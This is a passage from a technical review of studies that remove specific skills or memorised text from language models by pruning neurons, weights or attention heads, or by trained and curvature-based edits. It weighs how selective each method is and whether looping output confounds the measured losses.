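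### Separating Python from other code

Removing Python while keeping other code was harder than removing code while keeping general text. The data may be part of the reason. Python is a subset of the Code dataset, and Pochinkov and Schoots don't mention filtering it out for this pair, so a model that forgot only Python would probably still lose accuracy on the retain set. Programming languages also have a lot in common, and later studies suggest that models use some of the same neurons for several of them.

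*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports how deleting neurons specific to one programming language affected generated programs. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the Python neurons reduced performance in JavaScript by 77.6 per cent, and deleting the C++ neurons reduced performance in Java by 35.8 per cent. In the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, deleting the C++ neurons reduced performance in Java by 23.6 per cent, but deleting the Python neurons had a negligible effect on JavaScript. The overlap between languages therefore varies by model as well as by language pair.

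*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which measured perplexity, found cleaner separation. Switching off 400 neurons selected for one language noticeably affected that language and had almost no effect on the others. With other numbers of neurons, the method failed to find such a set for some languages. The studies selected neurons in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable, but some of the difference may arise because writing a working program is a stricter test than predicting the next token of an existing one.

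### Skill removal since 2025

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, retested selective pruning on Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and two Llama 3 models. They used GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, to represent mathematics and MBPP, which contains short Python exercises, to represent coding. Selective pruning removed mathematics and kept coding. When they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even with 0.01 per cent of the MLP neurons pruned (about 46 neurons in Llama 3 8B).

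Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that coding and mathematics share neurons, but sharing alone does not explain why the method worked in one direction and failed in the other. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the pruning removed a few neurons that all text depends on. Such neurons can still score high enough to be pruned. One that averages 30 on code and 10 on mathematics scores about 3 and may be among the first removed, however important it is for both.

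Their own two methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene in the MLPs while the model runs. The first, Neuron Adjust, estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's input on the forget set (f) and the retain set (r). When a new value v looks more typical of the forget set, the method replaces it, with a probability that depends on how much more typical it is, by

v′ = μᵣ − σᵣ (v − μ_f) / σ_f.

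This moves the value into the usual range for the retain set and flips it to the other side of that set's mean. The method treats neurons as having several uses. In Gemma 2B, for example, Li and colleagues found neurons that responded to both programming keywords and numbers. Deleting such a neuron would affect both skills.

The second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons of an MLP together. It draws a box around the activations that the forget set produces and stops the model with an error message whenever a new prompt's activations fall inside the box. On Llama 3 70B, with both skills as targets, accuracy fell from 47.5 to 8.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 61.1 to 0.5 per cent on MBPP, while MMLU went from 64.9 to 64.8. These are the best selectivity figures in the study. They show that MLP activations are enough to recognise a coding prompt, but the method leaves the ability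 to code in the weights.

Excluding neurons shared by several tasks before the deletion may work better than relying on a ratio. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports that, after this exclusion, the remaining task neurons mainly affect their own task and have weaker effects on the others.

### Whether the 2026 collapse was selective

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim for task-specific MLP neurons. They pruned four specialised Qwen2.5 models, two for mathematics and two for coding, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. For each MLP neuron, they subtracted its average activation on question answering and everyday conversation from its average on the target task, then divided by its standard deviation. They physically removed the same share of neurons from every block and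 left attention unchanged.

Removing the neurons with the lowest scores caused a gradual decline. The 7B mathematics model fell from 94.5 per cent on GSM8K to 92.2 after a 10 per cent cut and 57.9 after a 35 per cent cut. When the neurons with the highest scores were removed instead, which Siam and colleagues call reverse pruning, the models nearly failed at about 5 per cent and collapsed completely near 10 per cent. The contrast is good evidence that the scores identify neurons the target task needs, but it does not show whether other skills survived the same cut.

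Siam and colleagues report that performance on question answering and conversation stayed "relatively stable" under reverse pruning. This is evidence that the pruning was selective, since removing neurons that all text depends on should have made those answers collapse too. But they measured only how similar the pruned model's answers were to the original model's, on 200 prompts per task. An answer with the wrong year in an otherwise unchanged sentence would score as very similar. The measure also doesn't show whether the original answers were correct, which matters because these models specialise in other tasks.

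The choice of retained tasks also makes the test easier. Siam and colleagues did not test the mathematics models on code or the coding models on mathematics, because they expected the two skills to overlap. The neurons they removed might therefore support general step-by-step reasoning or long structured answers, rather than mathematics or coding specifically.

Untargeted damage can also hurt mathematics more than other tasks. When Ji and colleagues silenced 126 randomly chosen neurons in Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on a set of competition-style mathematics problems fell from 94.2 to 63.8 per cent, while its MMLU accuracy went from 82.1 to 82.4 per cent. By the usual calculation, this random damage has a selectivity of about 31 points for mathematics. Part of the difference may arise because long solutions give a damaged model more chances to go wrong than multiple-choice answers do. The Llama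 models in the same study showed much smaller drops.

After reverse pruning, the models in Siam and colleagues' experiments often fell into loops or wrote nonsense, so a score of zero on GSM8K could reflect the loss of mathematical skill, the loss of the ability to finish an answer, or both. A milder cut removed the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of the 7B mathematics model's MLP neurons and left its attention weights unchanged. The model still solved 68.7 per cent of the problems, but 99.7 per cent of its outputs failed to end properly or fell into a loop. It often gave the correct answer, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

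## Removing mathematical skill with edits to every weight matrix

*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) introduced MathNeuro, which tries to remove a skill by deleting individual weights throughout the attention and MLP sublayers. In five models, it destroyed the ability to solve school-level word problems, but harmed reading comprehension and general knowledge only about as much as random deletions did. However, the word problems require a long written solution, while the other two tests only require a choice between given answers. A model that could no longer write coherently might therefore get similar scores to one that had lost its mathematical skill.

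### How MathNeuro chooses weights

MathNeuro takes its score from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by deleting their least important weights. For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j of a matrix to output i, the score is

Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼᵏ‖,

where k runs over the text samples and ‖Xⱼᵏ‖ is the norm of input j in sample k: the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens. A small weight on a very active input can therefore outscore a large weight on a quiet one. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights. MathNeuro instead looks among the highest, in four steps:

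1. Score every attention and MLP weight on samples of mathematics.
2. Score the same weights on samples from another task, either RACE (reading comprehension) or MMLU (general knowledge).
3. In each layer, list the top K per cent of weights for each task.
4. Cross off the mathematics list every weight that is also on the other list, and set the remaining ones to zero.

A matrix with three inputs and two outputs has six weights. Suppose the norms of its inputs are 1, 2 and 4 on mathematics, and 4, 2 and 1.5 on the other task.

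| Weight | Input | Value | Mathematics score | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| e | 2 | −3 | 6 | 6 |
| f | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

If K is one third, the mathematics list contains c and e and the other task's list contains a and e, so MathNeuro deletes only c. Without the subtraction it would also delete e, which matters just as much to the other task. If K is one half, the mathematics list contains c, e and f and the other list contains a, e and c, so MathNeuro deletes f and keeps c, even though c has the highest mathematics score. A larger K can therefore change which weights the method deletes without increasing their number. When K is 100 per cent, the method deletes nothing.

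A weight's size is the same in both scores, so its scores on the two tasks can differ only if the activity of its input differs. Weights c and f have the same input, and both score about 2.7 times as high on mathematics as on the other task. Like the neuron scores of Pochinkov and Schoots, these scores don't measure what the model loses when a weight is removed.

### Results on five models

Christ and colleagues tested Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They scored the weights on 500 samples per dataset and repeated each experiment five times with different samples. They tested mathematics with 200 GSM8K problems, each preceded by eight worked examples. They tried eight values of K from 0.01 to 15 per cent and reported the one that worked best for each model, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are. The best value was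 15 per cent for the smallest Llama model and 1 per cent for the largest.

Pruning eliminated mathematical performance in all five models. It also lowered scores on RACE and MMLU, about as much as deleting the same number of weights at random, so the evidence for selectivity is the contrast with random deletion. When the researchers skipped the subtraction and deleted the whole mathematics list, RACE and MMLU collapsed too. The whole list is much longer, but the number of weights cannot fully explain the difference, because deleting the unsubtracted list destroyed GSM8K accuracy even at the smallest K. The very highest-scoring weights are apparently essential to almost everything the model does, much like the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found.

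The subtraction removes most of the candidates from the list. In Llama 3.2 1B, with K at 15 per cent, the weights left on the list made up 1.84 per cent of the model when the other task was RACE and 1.51 per cent when it was MMLU, so more than four fifths of the top mathematics weights were also top weights for the other task. As in the toy example, a longer list did not always do more damage. The loss of GSM8K accuracy levelled off at a K of about 5 per cent and began to shrink above 10 per cent.

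Christ and colleagues also used RACE and MMLU to choose which weights to spare, so it matters that the results carried over to other tests. Weights chosen with GSM8K were also necessary for three other mathematics tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems. Pruning them mostly preserved performance on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and on predicting Wikipedia text. A fifth test of retained skills, on dialogue, is uninformative because no method harmed performance on it, not even the one without subtraction, and Christ and colleagues think the models were guessing even before pruning.

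The choice of weights also depends little on which samples are used. With 100 or more samples, the lists of weights chosen from two separate draws of text overlapped by roughly 95 per cent or more. One mathematics problem and one sample of the other task were enough to find weights whose removal destroyed GSM8K accuracy, although this damaged RACE and MMLU performance more than using larger samples did.

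### Gains from scaling and the spread over blocks

Christ and colleagues also tried multiplying the selected weights by a constant instead of deleting them. A factor of 1.1 worked best for the smaller models and 1.01 for the 8B model. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3 to 6 percentage points (a relative gain of 4 to 17 per cent), while RACE and MMLU barely changed. On MATH, the relative gain was 5 to 35 per cent.

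These gains are weaker evidence than the losses. On 200 problems, a gain of 3 to 6 points is 6 to 12 more correct answers, and the researchers chose the scale factor and K by trying several values and keeping the best. Scaling randomly chosen weights also helped some of the models, though not consistently. An edit can also improve a skill without strengthening the part of the network that carries it, so an improvement alone is weak evidence of where the skill is located. For example, *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that deleting a few attention heads from SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent on held-out problems.

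In Llama 3.2 1B, MathNeuro selected roughly the same number of weights in every block. Christ and colleagues conclude that the model distributes mathematical reasoning over its whole depth. But MathNeuro takes the top K per cent in each layer, so every block starts with the same number of candidates, and only the subtraction can make the counts uneven. The even spread therefore shows that the two lists overlap to a similar degree in every block. Ranking all the model's weights in a single list could give a different distribution.

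The counts are per block and do not separate attention weights from MLP weights. MLPs hold about four fifths of a block's weights, so a fixed percentage of each layer yields mostly MLP candidates, but it is unknown how many of them remain after the subtraction. Christ and colleagues also did not prune the listed attention and MLP weights separately, so the experiments cannot show which of the two caused the loss of mathematical skill.

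### Lost mathematics or lost writing

As with the models that Siam and colleagues pruned, a GSM8K score near zero could mean that the model lost its mathematical skill or that it could no longer finish an answer. None of the tasks that Christ and colleagues used to check for retained skills required the model to write anything. They do not state how they scored the options on RACE and MMLU, but their software, EleutherAI's evaluation harness, normally compares the probabilities that the model gives to each option.

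The paper's sample answers from the pruned Llama 3.2 1B show that this concern is real. One problem asks how much more money a girl needs for a 100-dollar wallet, given her savings and gifts from her parents and grandparents. The intact model solved it correctly. After pruning with RACE as the other task, the model restated a few amounts and then repeated a sentence about a 15-dollar gift until the output ended. After pruning with MMLU, it repeatedly wrote that the grandparents gave "$15 twice as much as her parents" and restarted its solution under new letters. Both pruned versions failed to finish a solution, rather than finishing one with an arithmetic mistake.

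The pruning had not destroyed fluency in general. When asked for a psychiatric diagnosis in an MMLU question, the same two pruned models each wrote a grammatical paragraph on the subject, although the one pruned with MMLU chose the wrong answer and gave a muddled explanation. However, the samples cover only one model and one question per task, and the MMLU answer is less demanding to write than a solution to the wallet problem, because symptoms can be listed in almost any order, while each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

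MathQA, one of the additional tests, provides better evidence that the models lost mathematics itself. Accuracy also fell on this multiple-choice mathematics test, which an inability to write long answers would not explain. This result doesn't show how much of the much more severe failure on GSM8K was due to looping. It would help to test the same pruned models on GSM8K problems with four answer choices and on a retained task that requires a long chain of reasoning without numbers.

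### Removing arithmetic through attention heads alone

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed mathematical skill by zeroing the outputs of whole attention heads, leaving the MLPs unchanged. This is equivalent to deleting those heads' slices of the O matrix. Testing each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads separately would take 1,024 evaluations, so they instead silenced a different random subset in each of 100 or more runs and recorded the accuracy on 100 problems. They then estimated how much each head contributed, using a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This assumes that the effects of silencing several heads roughly add up, which is often untrue in a transformer but was accurate enough here to find heads that matter.

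In six Llama and Qwen models, silencing the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22.8 to 60.5 percentage points, while the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. On its own, this result would have the same weakness as MathNeuro's, since GSM8K requires writing and the multiple-choice benchmarks don't. But Bair and colleagues also used Arithmetic, a dataset of short sums that they scored from the probabilities of the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing the heads they had found with GSM8K lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, compared with 40.6 on GSM8K. Loss of fluency cannot account for the drop on Arithmetic, because the model didn't have to write out its answers.

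Two heads in the middle of the model accounted for most of the GSM8K loss, about 35 points. Earlier work had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This fits the usual view of attention as the part that moves information. Without these heads, later components may not receive the numbers they need, wherever the calculation happens. Bair and colleagues also found that a model with only its task-specific heads and few others performed poorly, so these heads are necessary for arithmetic but far from sufficient.

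These results exclude another group of heads that affected many tasks at once. Most of these "universal heads" are in the first two blocks. Silencing one in the second block of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81.3 points on mathematics and 37.9 on the four general benchmarks. The text also broke down. On GSM8K, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, much like MathNeuro's pruned Llama. On one coding test, it returned the same prime-checking function for every question, and on another it produced only repeated punctuation marks.

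Whether attention damage ruins the text therefore depends heavily on which heads are damaged. Damaging one head out of 1,024 was enough to make the model repeat itself, while removing five others took away much of its arithmetic ability and left its general scores almost unchanged. Those scores come from multiple-choice tests, so the model with five heads removed may still have milder problems in its writing.

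### SCALPEL's trained edits

In January 2026, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, took a different approach and trained an edit to remove each skill. The edit can change all seven attention and MLP matrices of a Llama block. It replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + 8BA,

where A has two rows and B has two columns. A measures how far the input points in each of two directions, and B turns those two numbers into a change in the output. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

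Each training example has a right answer and a wrong one, such as "Sonne" and "Mond" (sun and moon) for the German word for "sun". Training reduces the gap between them,

log p(right) − log p(wrong),

and a penalty discourages the edit from producing any output on general text. Further penalties keep the edit small and push it towards few components. In the main comparison, Fu and colleagues allowed changes to only ten components per skill.

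The model tested was Llama 3.2 1B. The target score is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The retained score is the model's average accuracy over 24 kinds of task. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Skill removed | Target drop | Retained drop | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Common sense | 21 | 3 | 18 |
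| Identifying the indirect object | 43 | 1 | 42 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analogies | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.1 before the edits and no more than 11.2 after them. Eight other methods, which located important components and corrupted them with noise, did worse. The one that most impaired indirect-object identification lowered the target score by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the retained score from 50 to 4 per cent. The comparison favours SCALPEL because it trains directly on both goals, whereas the other methods were mostly designed to find components rather than remove skills.

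SCALPEL's target tasks only require the model to rank two answers, while its retained tasks require the model to generate an answer, so an edit that damaged the model's writing would make the results look less selective. The generated answers are very short, though, often a single word such as "puppy" or "yes", so they can't show whether the model loops or drifts in longer text. Each target test also has only 20 to 40 questions, so a drop of 20 percentage points represents just four to eight questions.

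### Whether SCALPEL removes skills or reverses answers

Fu and colleagues included mathematics in a wider test of 24 skills on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero, while perplexity stayed at 11.1 and the retained score rose from 49.7 to 51.6 per cent. The zero is suspicious, even though these results look nearly perfect. On a choice between two answers, a model that had simply lost the skill would be right about half the time. Choosing the wrong answer every time may require much of the same knowledge as choosing the right one.

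The training formula encourages this because, as printed, it keeps decreasing after the two probabilities become equal, so training still rewards edits that make the wrong answer more likely. One of the paper's examples shows such a reversal. Given the start of a sentence in which Diego gives a gift to somebody, the intact model gave the correct name, "Estelle", a probability 0.31 higher than that of "Diego", while the edited model gave it a probability 0.22 lower.

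SCALPEL is therefore not strictly an ablation. Zeroing a weight only removes what it contributed, while a trained edit can also add a new response that overrides a skill the model still has. A successful edit proves that a small change to the weights can alter the answers to a certain kind of question, but not that the skill was in the directions that changed.

Other skills in the wider test were harder to separate. Removing common sense reduced the retained score from 49.7 to 37.9 per cent, and removing "language generation" raised perplexity from 11.1 to 50.6, which is an increase in loss of about 1.5 nats. Spatial reasoning improved slightly under the edit meant to remove it. Fu and colleagues suggest that skills such as dialogue and text generation depend on mechanisms that many other skills share.

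To locate each skill, the researchers measured the size of the trained change in each weight matrix and summed these sizes by layer. Edits targeting basic language skills were largest in the early to middle layers, those targeting complex reasoning in the middle to late layers, and those targeting creative tasks later still. In a set of 67 grammar tests, edits targeting word forms peaked earlier than those targeting sentence structure, while those involving meaning had no common position. The paper does not report how much of each edit was in attention and how much in the MLP, although the method measures each matrix separately.

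MathNeuro found that the weights it identified were spread evenly over the same model. This does not contradict SCALPEL's result, because each method is biased towards the pattern it found. MathNeuro gives every layer an equal quota, while SCALPEL has a penalty that favours a few large changes over many small ones.

Fu and colleagues also argue that skills occupy only a few directions, because edits with four or eight directions removed less of the skill than edits with two. For indirect objects, the drop was 43 points with two directions and 25 with eight. But an eight-direction edit can do everything a two-direction edit can by leaving six directions unused, so its weaker result must come from the training. One possible cause is the multiplier in front of BA, which is 16 divided by the number of directions. If the researchers kept that rule, the multiplier was 8 with two directions and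 only 2 with eight.

### Attention output matrices and reasoning across languages

A compression study gives indirect evidence about one attention matrix. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning* (2026), Kurz, Chen and colleagues deleted the least important half of the weights in multilingual Llama 3 and Aya 23 models. They judged importance using sample text in one of seven languages, then tested the pruned models in several. Sample text in the test language gave the lowest perplexity, but often not the best accuracy on questions that need knowledge or reasoning. They conclude that pruning preserves language-specific features better than features shared across all languages, and that the shared features matter more for reasoning.

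They then compared the weights that pruning deleted from Llama 3 8B when it used three different samples of text in the same language. The deleted weights were nearly the same in the first layer's Q, K and V matrices but varied more in the output matrix O, especially after the twentieth layer. Kurz and colleagues take this to mean that pruning cannot reliably find the essential weights in O, which they describe as partly responsible for the model's reasoning in any language.

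This is a plausible reading, but they did not test it by damaging O alone and measuring reasoning. Unstable choices could equally mean that many weights in O are similarly important, so it hardly matters which ones are removed. In the comparison between languages, the MLP's down matrix showed the same pattern as O, with the closest agreement in the middle layers and less at either end, so that comparison does not single out attention either. Both matrices write their sublayer's result to the residual stream, and that shared role may matter more than whether they belong to attention or the MLP. Bair and colleagues' work on arithmetic heads is stronger evidence that some reasoning depends on what passes through O, because they removed specific slices of it and measured the loss.

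### The missing matched comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of including attention weights in an ablation. That would require applying the same selection rule first to MLP weights alone and then to all weights, and scoring the text that each damaged model writes. A single search of arXiv preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment, but a search that narrow could easily have missed one. The closest earlier experiment is Pochinkov and Schoots's joint pruning run, but they did not score generated text in it.

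MathNeuro could easily be adapted to test this. Its scores could be used to select the same number of weights from the MLPs alone, from attention alone, or from both, with random deletions of the same size in the same matrices as controls. If attention damage breaks the text, the attention-only and combined versions should loop more often than the MLP-only version at an equal loss of mathematical skill, including in long answers that contain no mathematics. The MLP-only version might well reproduce most of that loss, since edits to MLP weights alone can impair a model's arithmetic even when they target something else.

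## Editing MLP weights alone to suppress memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited six MLP matrices in a language model to stop it from reciting its training data. The edit, developed at Goodfire, removed almost all exact recitation. It also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, which were not targets, but logical reasoning held up and most sample texts stayed readable. This fits the expectation that MLP damage removes knowledge and spares fluency. But other changes confined to the MLP turn a model's text into nonsense, and in some models zeroing a single weight is enough.

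### Why memorised text depends on flat directions

Loss curvature describes how fast the prediction loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the weights of a well-trained model move a small distance t along some direction, the loss rises by about ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. A slight change in a high-curvature direction therefore raises the loss a lot, while the weights can move along a flat direction, where c is close to zero, with little effect.

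Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorised examples. A model that reproduces a passage word for word relies on precise weight values, so a small change to them sharply increases the loss on that passage. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over a large body of text, which gives the directions used for memorisation a low curvature. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction in weight space, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Each direction's average curvature is then only 0.1. A direction that supports grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is also 1. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised passages before it removes shared skills.

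Activity inside the model supports this. At the input to the MLP in block 22, the half of the directions with lower curvature responded 23.1 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to the other text.

### Estimating curvature from activations and gradients

An exact calculation would need a second derivative for every pair of weights, or about 3.4 quadrillion for a single gate matrix in Llama 3.1 8B. Merullo and colleagues used a 2015 approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which would need only 222 million numbers for the same matrix.

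Let a be the vector entering a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient at its output, meaning how much the loss would change if each output entry changed slightly. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then gaᵀ. Now take a component uvᵀ, which reads from the input direction v and writes to the output direction u. The gradient along this component is (u · g)(v · a). If the next tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions, the average square of this number equals the average curvature. K-FAC simplifies the calculation by treating the two factors as independent:

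curvature of uvᵀ ≈ average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)².

Both averages come from covariance matrices, G for the gradients and A for the activations. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the estimated curvature of their component is λᵢμⱼ. It is high when the input direction is often strongly active and the output direction often affects the loss. Merullo and colleagues estimated both matrices from about 20 million tokens of training text. The edit then has four steps:

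1. Write the matrix as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
2. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ.
3. Keep components from the top of the list until they account for 60 per cent of the total curvature.
4. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for all the others.

For a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, suppose the eigenvalues of G are 8 and 2 and those of A are 5 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 40, 10, 8 and 2, which add up to 60. The first accounts for two thirds of the total, which is above the 60 per cent threshold, so the edit deletes the other three. An edit can delete most of a matrix's components because the threshold is a share of the curvature, not of the weights.

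The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have published its training data. Merullo and colleagues edited six of the model's 96 MLP matrices, the gate and up matrices in blocks 23, 24 and 25, and left the down matrices and all attention weights unchanged. Estimating the curvature requires no examples of memorised text, but the researchers needed such examples to choose the blocks, because they tried many combinations of blocks and thresholds and checked which ones suppressed recitation.

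### Losses in recitation, recall and arithmetic

The recitation test gave the model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and had it generate the next 48, always choosing the most probable token. The edit reduced the share of passages reproduced exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. On famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Perplexity on Pile10k, a sample of general text, rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 0.18 nats in loss.

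The edit suppresses memorised text but may not erase it. In a stress test that perturbed the positions of the prompts, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some back.

The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. In the main comparison, the edited model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 per cent on open-book questions, where the prompt includes a text containing the answer. It kept 74 to 86 per cent on closed-book questions, which require recall from the weights, and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. These ranges cover only selected tests. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original score.

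Closed-book and open-book tests are useful to compare because they can use the same questions. After the edit, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent without a source text, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. The edited model could therefore still read a question and give an answer, and most of the damage was to recall.

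Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive dropped by 78 per cent relative to the original model, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed by only a few points. The averaging argument predicts this, since few texts use the directions that support a rare fact. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

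### Wrong sums at the end of correct reasoning

GSM8K accuracy fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then added all three numbers to get 260. The edited model wrote the same solution word for word until the last sum, where it gave 220.

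The model in this example could still write a solution, and it multiplied correctly twice before it failed to add. The sample solutions from a model pruned with MathNeuro, by contrast, fell into loops. Merullo and colleagues note that not all the edited model's answers were this close to the originals, so the example doesn't show how much of the 22.8-point drop came from arithmetic slips. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also suggest that the loss was selective. Accuracy fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent on mathematics but barely changed on computer science, going from 26.1 to 26.3 per cent.

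The paper's example of improved logic is less convincing. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the original model answers True and the edited model correctly answers False, but the edited model makes two mistakes in its working. It groups the terms in the wrong order, then evaluates "False or not (True)" as True. It still reaches the right answer because the "and False" at the end makes the result False whatever comes before it. Accuracy on the whole set of such problems rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, but this example is not evidence that the model reasons better.

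Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may calculate with directions that few other tasks use. They also acknowledge that a flat direction could belong to a precise and general procedure. The directions used in a sound method for addition would look flat if few of the 20 million tokens involved addition. Re-estimating the curvature on text full of arithmetic would help to separate these possibilities. If the model adds by a general procedure, the directions it uses should then have high curvature, and the edit should spare them.

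### The missing attention edit

These results are good evidence that editing a few MLP matrices can impair recall and arithmetic without destroying the model's ability to write. They do not show that arithmetic is located in blocks 23 to 25. The researchers chose those blocks because editing them suppressed recitation, and the same edit harmed recitation, factual recall and arithmetic. Similar edits elsewhere might damage arithmetic just as much.

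Merullo and colleagues also did not edit the attention weights. K-FAC works for any linear weight matrix, so they could have used the same procedure on Q, K, V and O. An attention edit that raised perplexity by the same 0.18 nats might have broken the text, as is usually expected. It might equally have impaired recall and arithmetic but left the text readable, in which case the pattern would reflect flat directions and have little to do with the type of sublayer.

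The evidence that fluency survived is also thin. The paper prints about 20 continuations per model, each cut off after roughly 50 characters, and does not score them. Most read well. Given the start of an Emily Dickinson poem, the edited model wrote new lines in her style, with her dashes, instead of reciting the poem. Others show signs of repetition. After stating that the capital of France is Paris, the edited model immediately began to repeat the statement, while the original model went on to describe the city. The original model also repeats itself on some prompts, and the samples are too short to show how often either model loops in longer text.

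### A trained mask that produces nonsense

Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to delete. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues introduced it in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024). The version used on OLMo-2 trains a mask over individual MLP weights to produce a high loss on a set of memorised passages and a low loss on ordinary text, then sets the selected weights to zero.

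The table compares the two edits on the 7B model. All figures are percentages except perplexity.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation, training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Exact recitation, quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Perplexity on Pile10k | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
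| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Judging sentences about sport | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Adjective order | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Sorting words | 13.6 | 13.6 | 0.4 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed passages like those it had trained on, but was much less effective on quotations. At a similar perplexity, it harmed arithmetic far less than the curvature edit did. It therefore serves as a partial control, showing that MLP damage of this size does not always cause such a large loss of arithmetic. BalancedSubnet did more harm than the curvature edit to word order, word sorting and judgements about sport, so two edits confined to the MLP can damage quite different abilities.

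The generated text differs even more. On seven of the ten memorised prompts shown for the 7B model, the model edited with BalancedSubnet began repeating the word "measure". The 1B model produced strings of numbers. Some common prompts caused the same failure. Given "The opposite of up is", the 7B model answered "down" and then repeated "measure".

The training objective probably explains most of this. The loss on a memorised passage is highest when the model gives almost no probability to the correct next word, and that part of the objective does not reward a sensible alternative. Training selected the deleted weights because removing them damages predictions on these passages, so they need not have supported fluency in the original model. Still, deleting only MLP weights was enough to produce endless repetition, as in the models that Siam and colleagues pruned.

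The problem barely shows in scores on ordinary text. BalancedSubnet's perplexity is only 0.03 nats above the curvature edit's, and on the 1B model it is lower, 25.41 against 26.53. On a measure of how well an edited model's ten most likely next tokens match the original ranking, BalancedSubnet scored 0.97 out of 1 and the curvature edit 0.91. From these scores alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that BalancedSubnet had disturbed the text less.

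Sakarvadia and colleagues argue that learned masks locate the weights responsible for memorisation more precisely than other methods do, but they also report that BalancedSubnet deleted significantly more weights than any other method they tried. Its success may therefore come partly from deleting more weights, as well as from locating them more precisely.

### Missing words after truncation

Merullo and colleagues tested a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components ordered by how much each contributes to the matrix. The edit deletes the smallest components, which requires no text. Applying it to the MLP in block 21 of the 7B model reduced exact recitation to 3.0 per cent on training text and 17.5 per cent on quotations. Perplexity was 22.49, slightly better than after the curvature edit.

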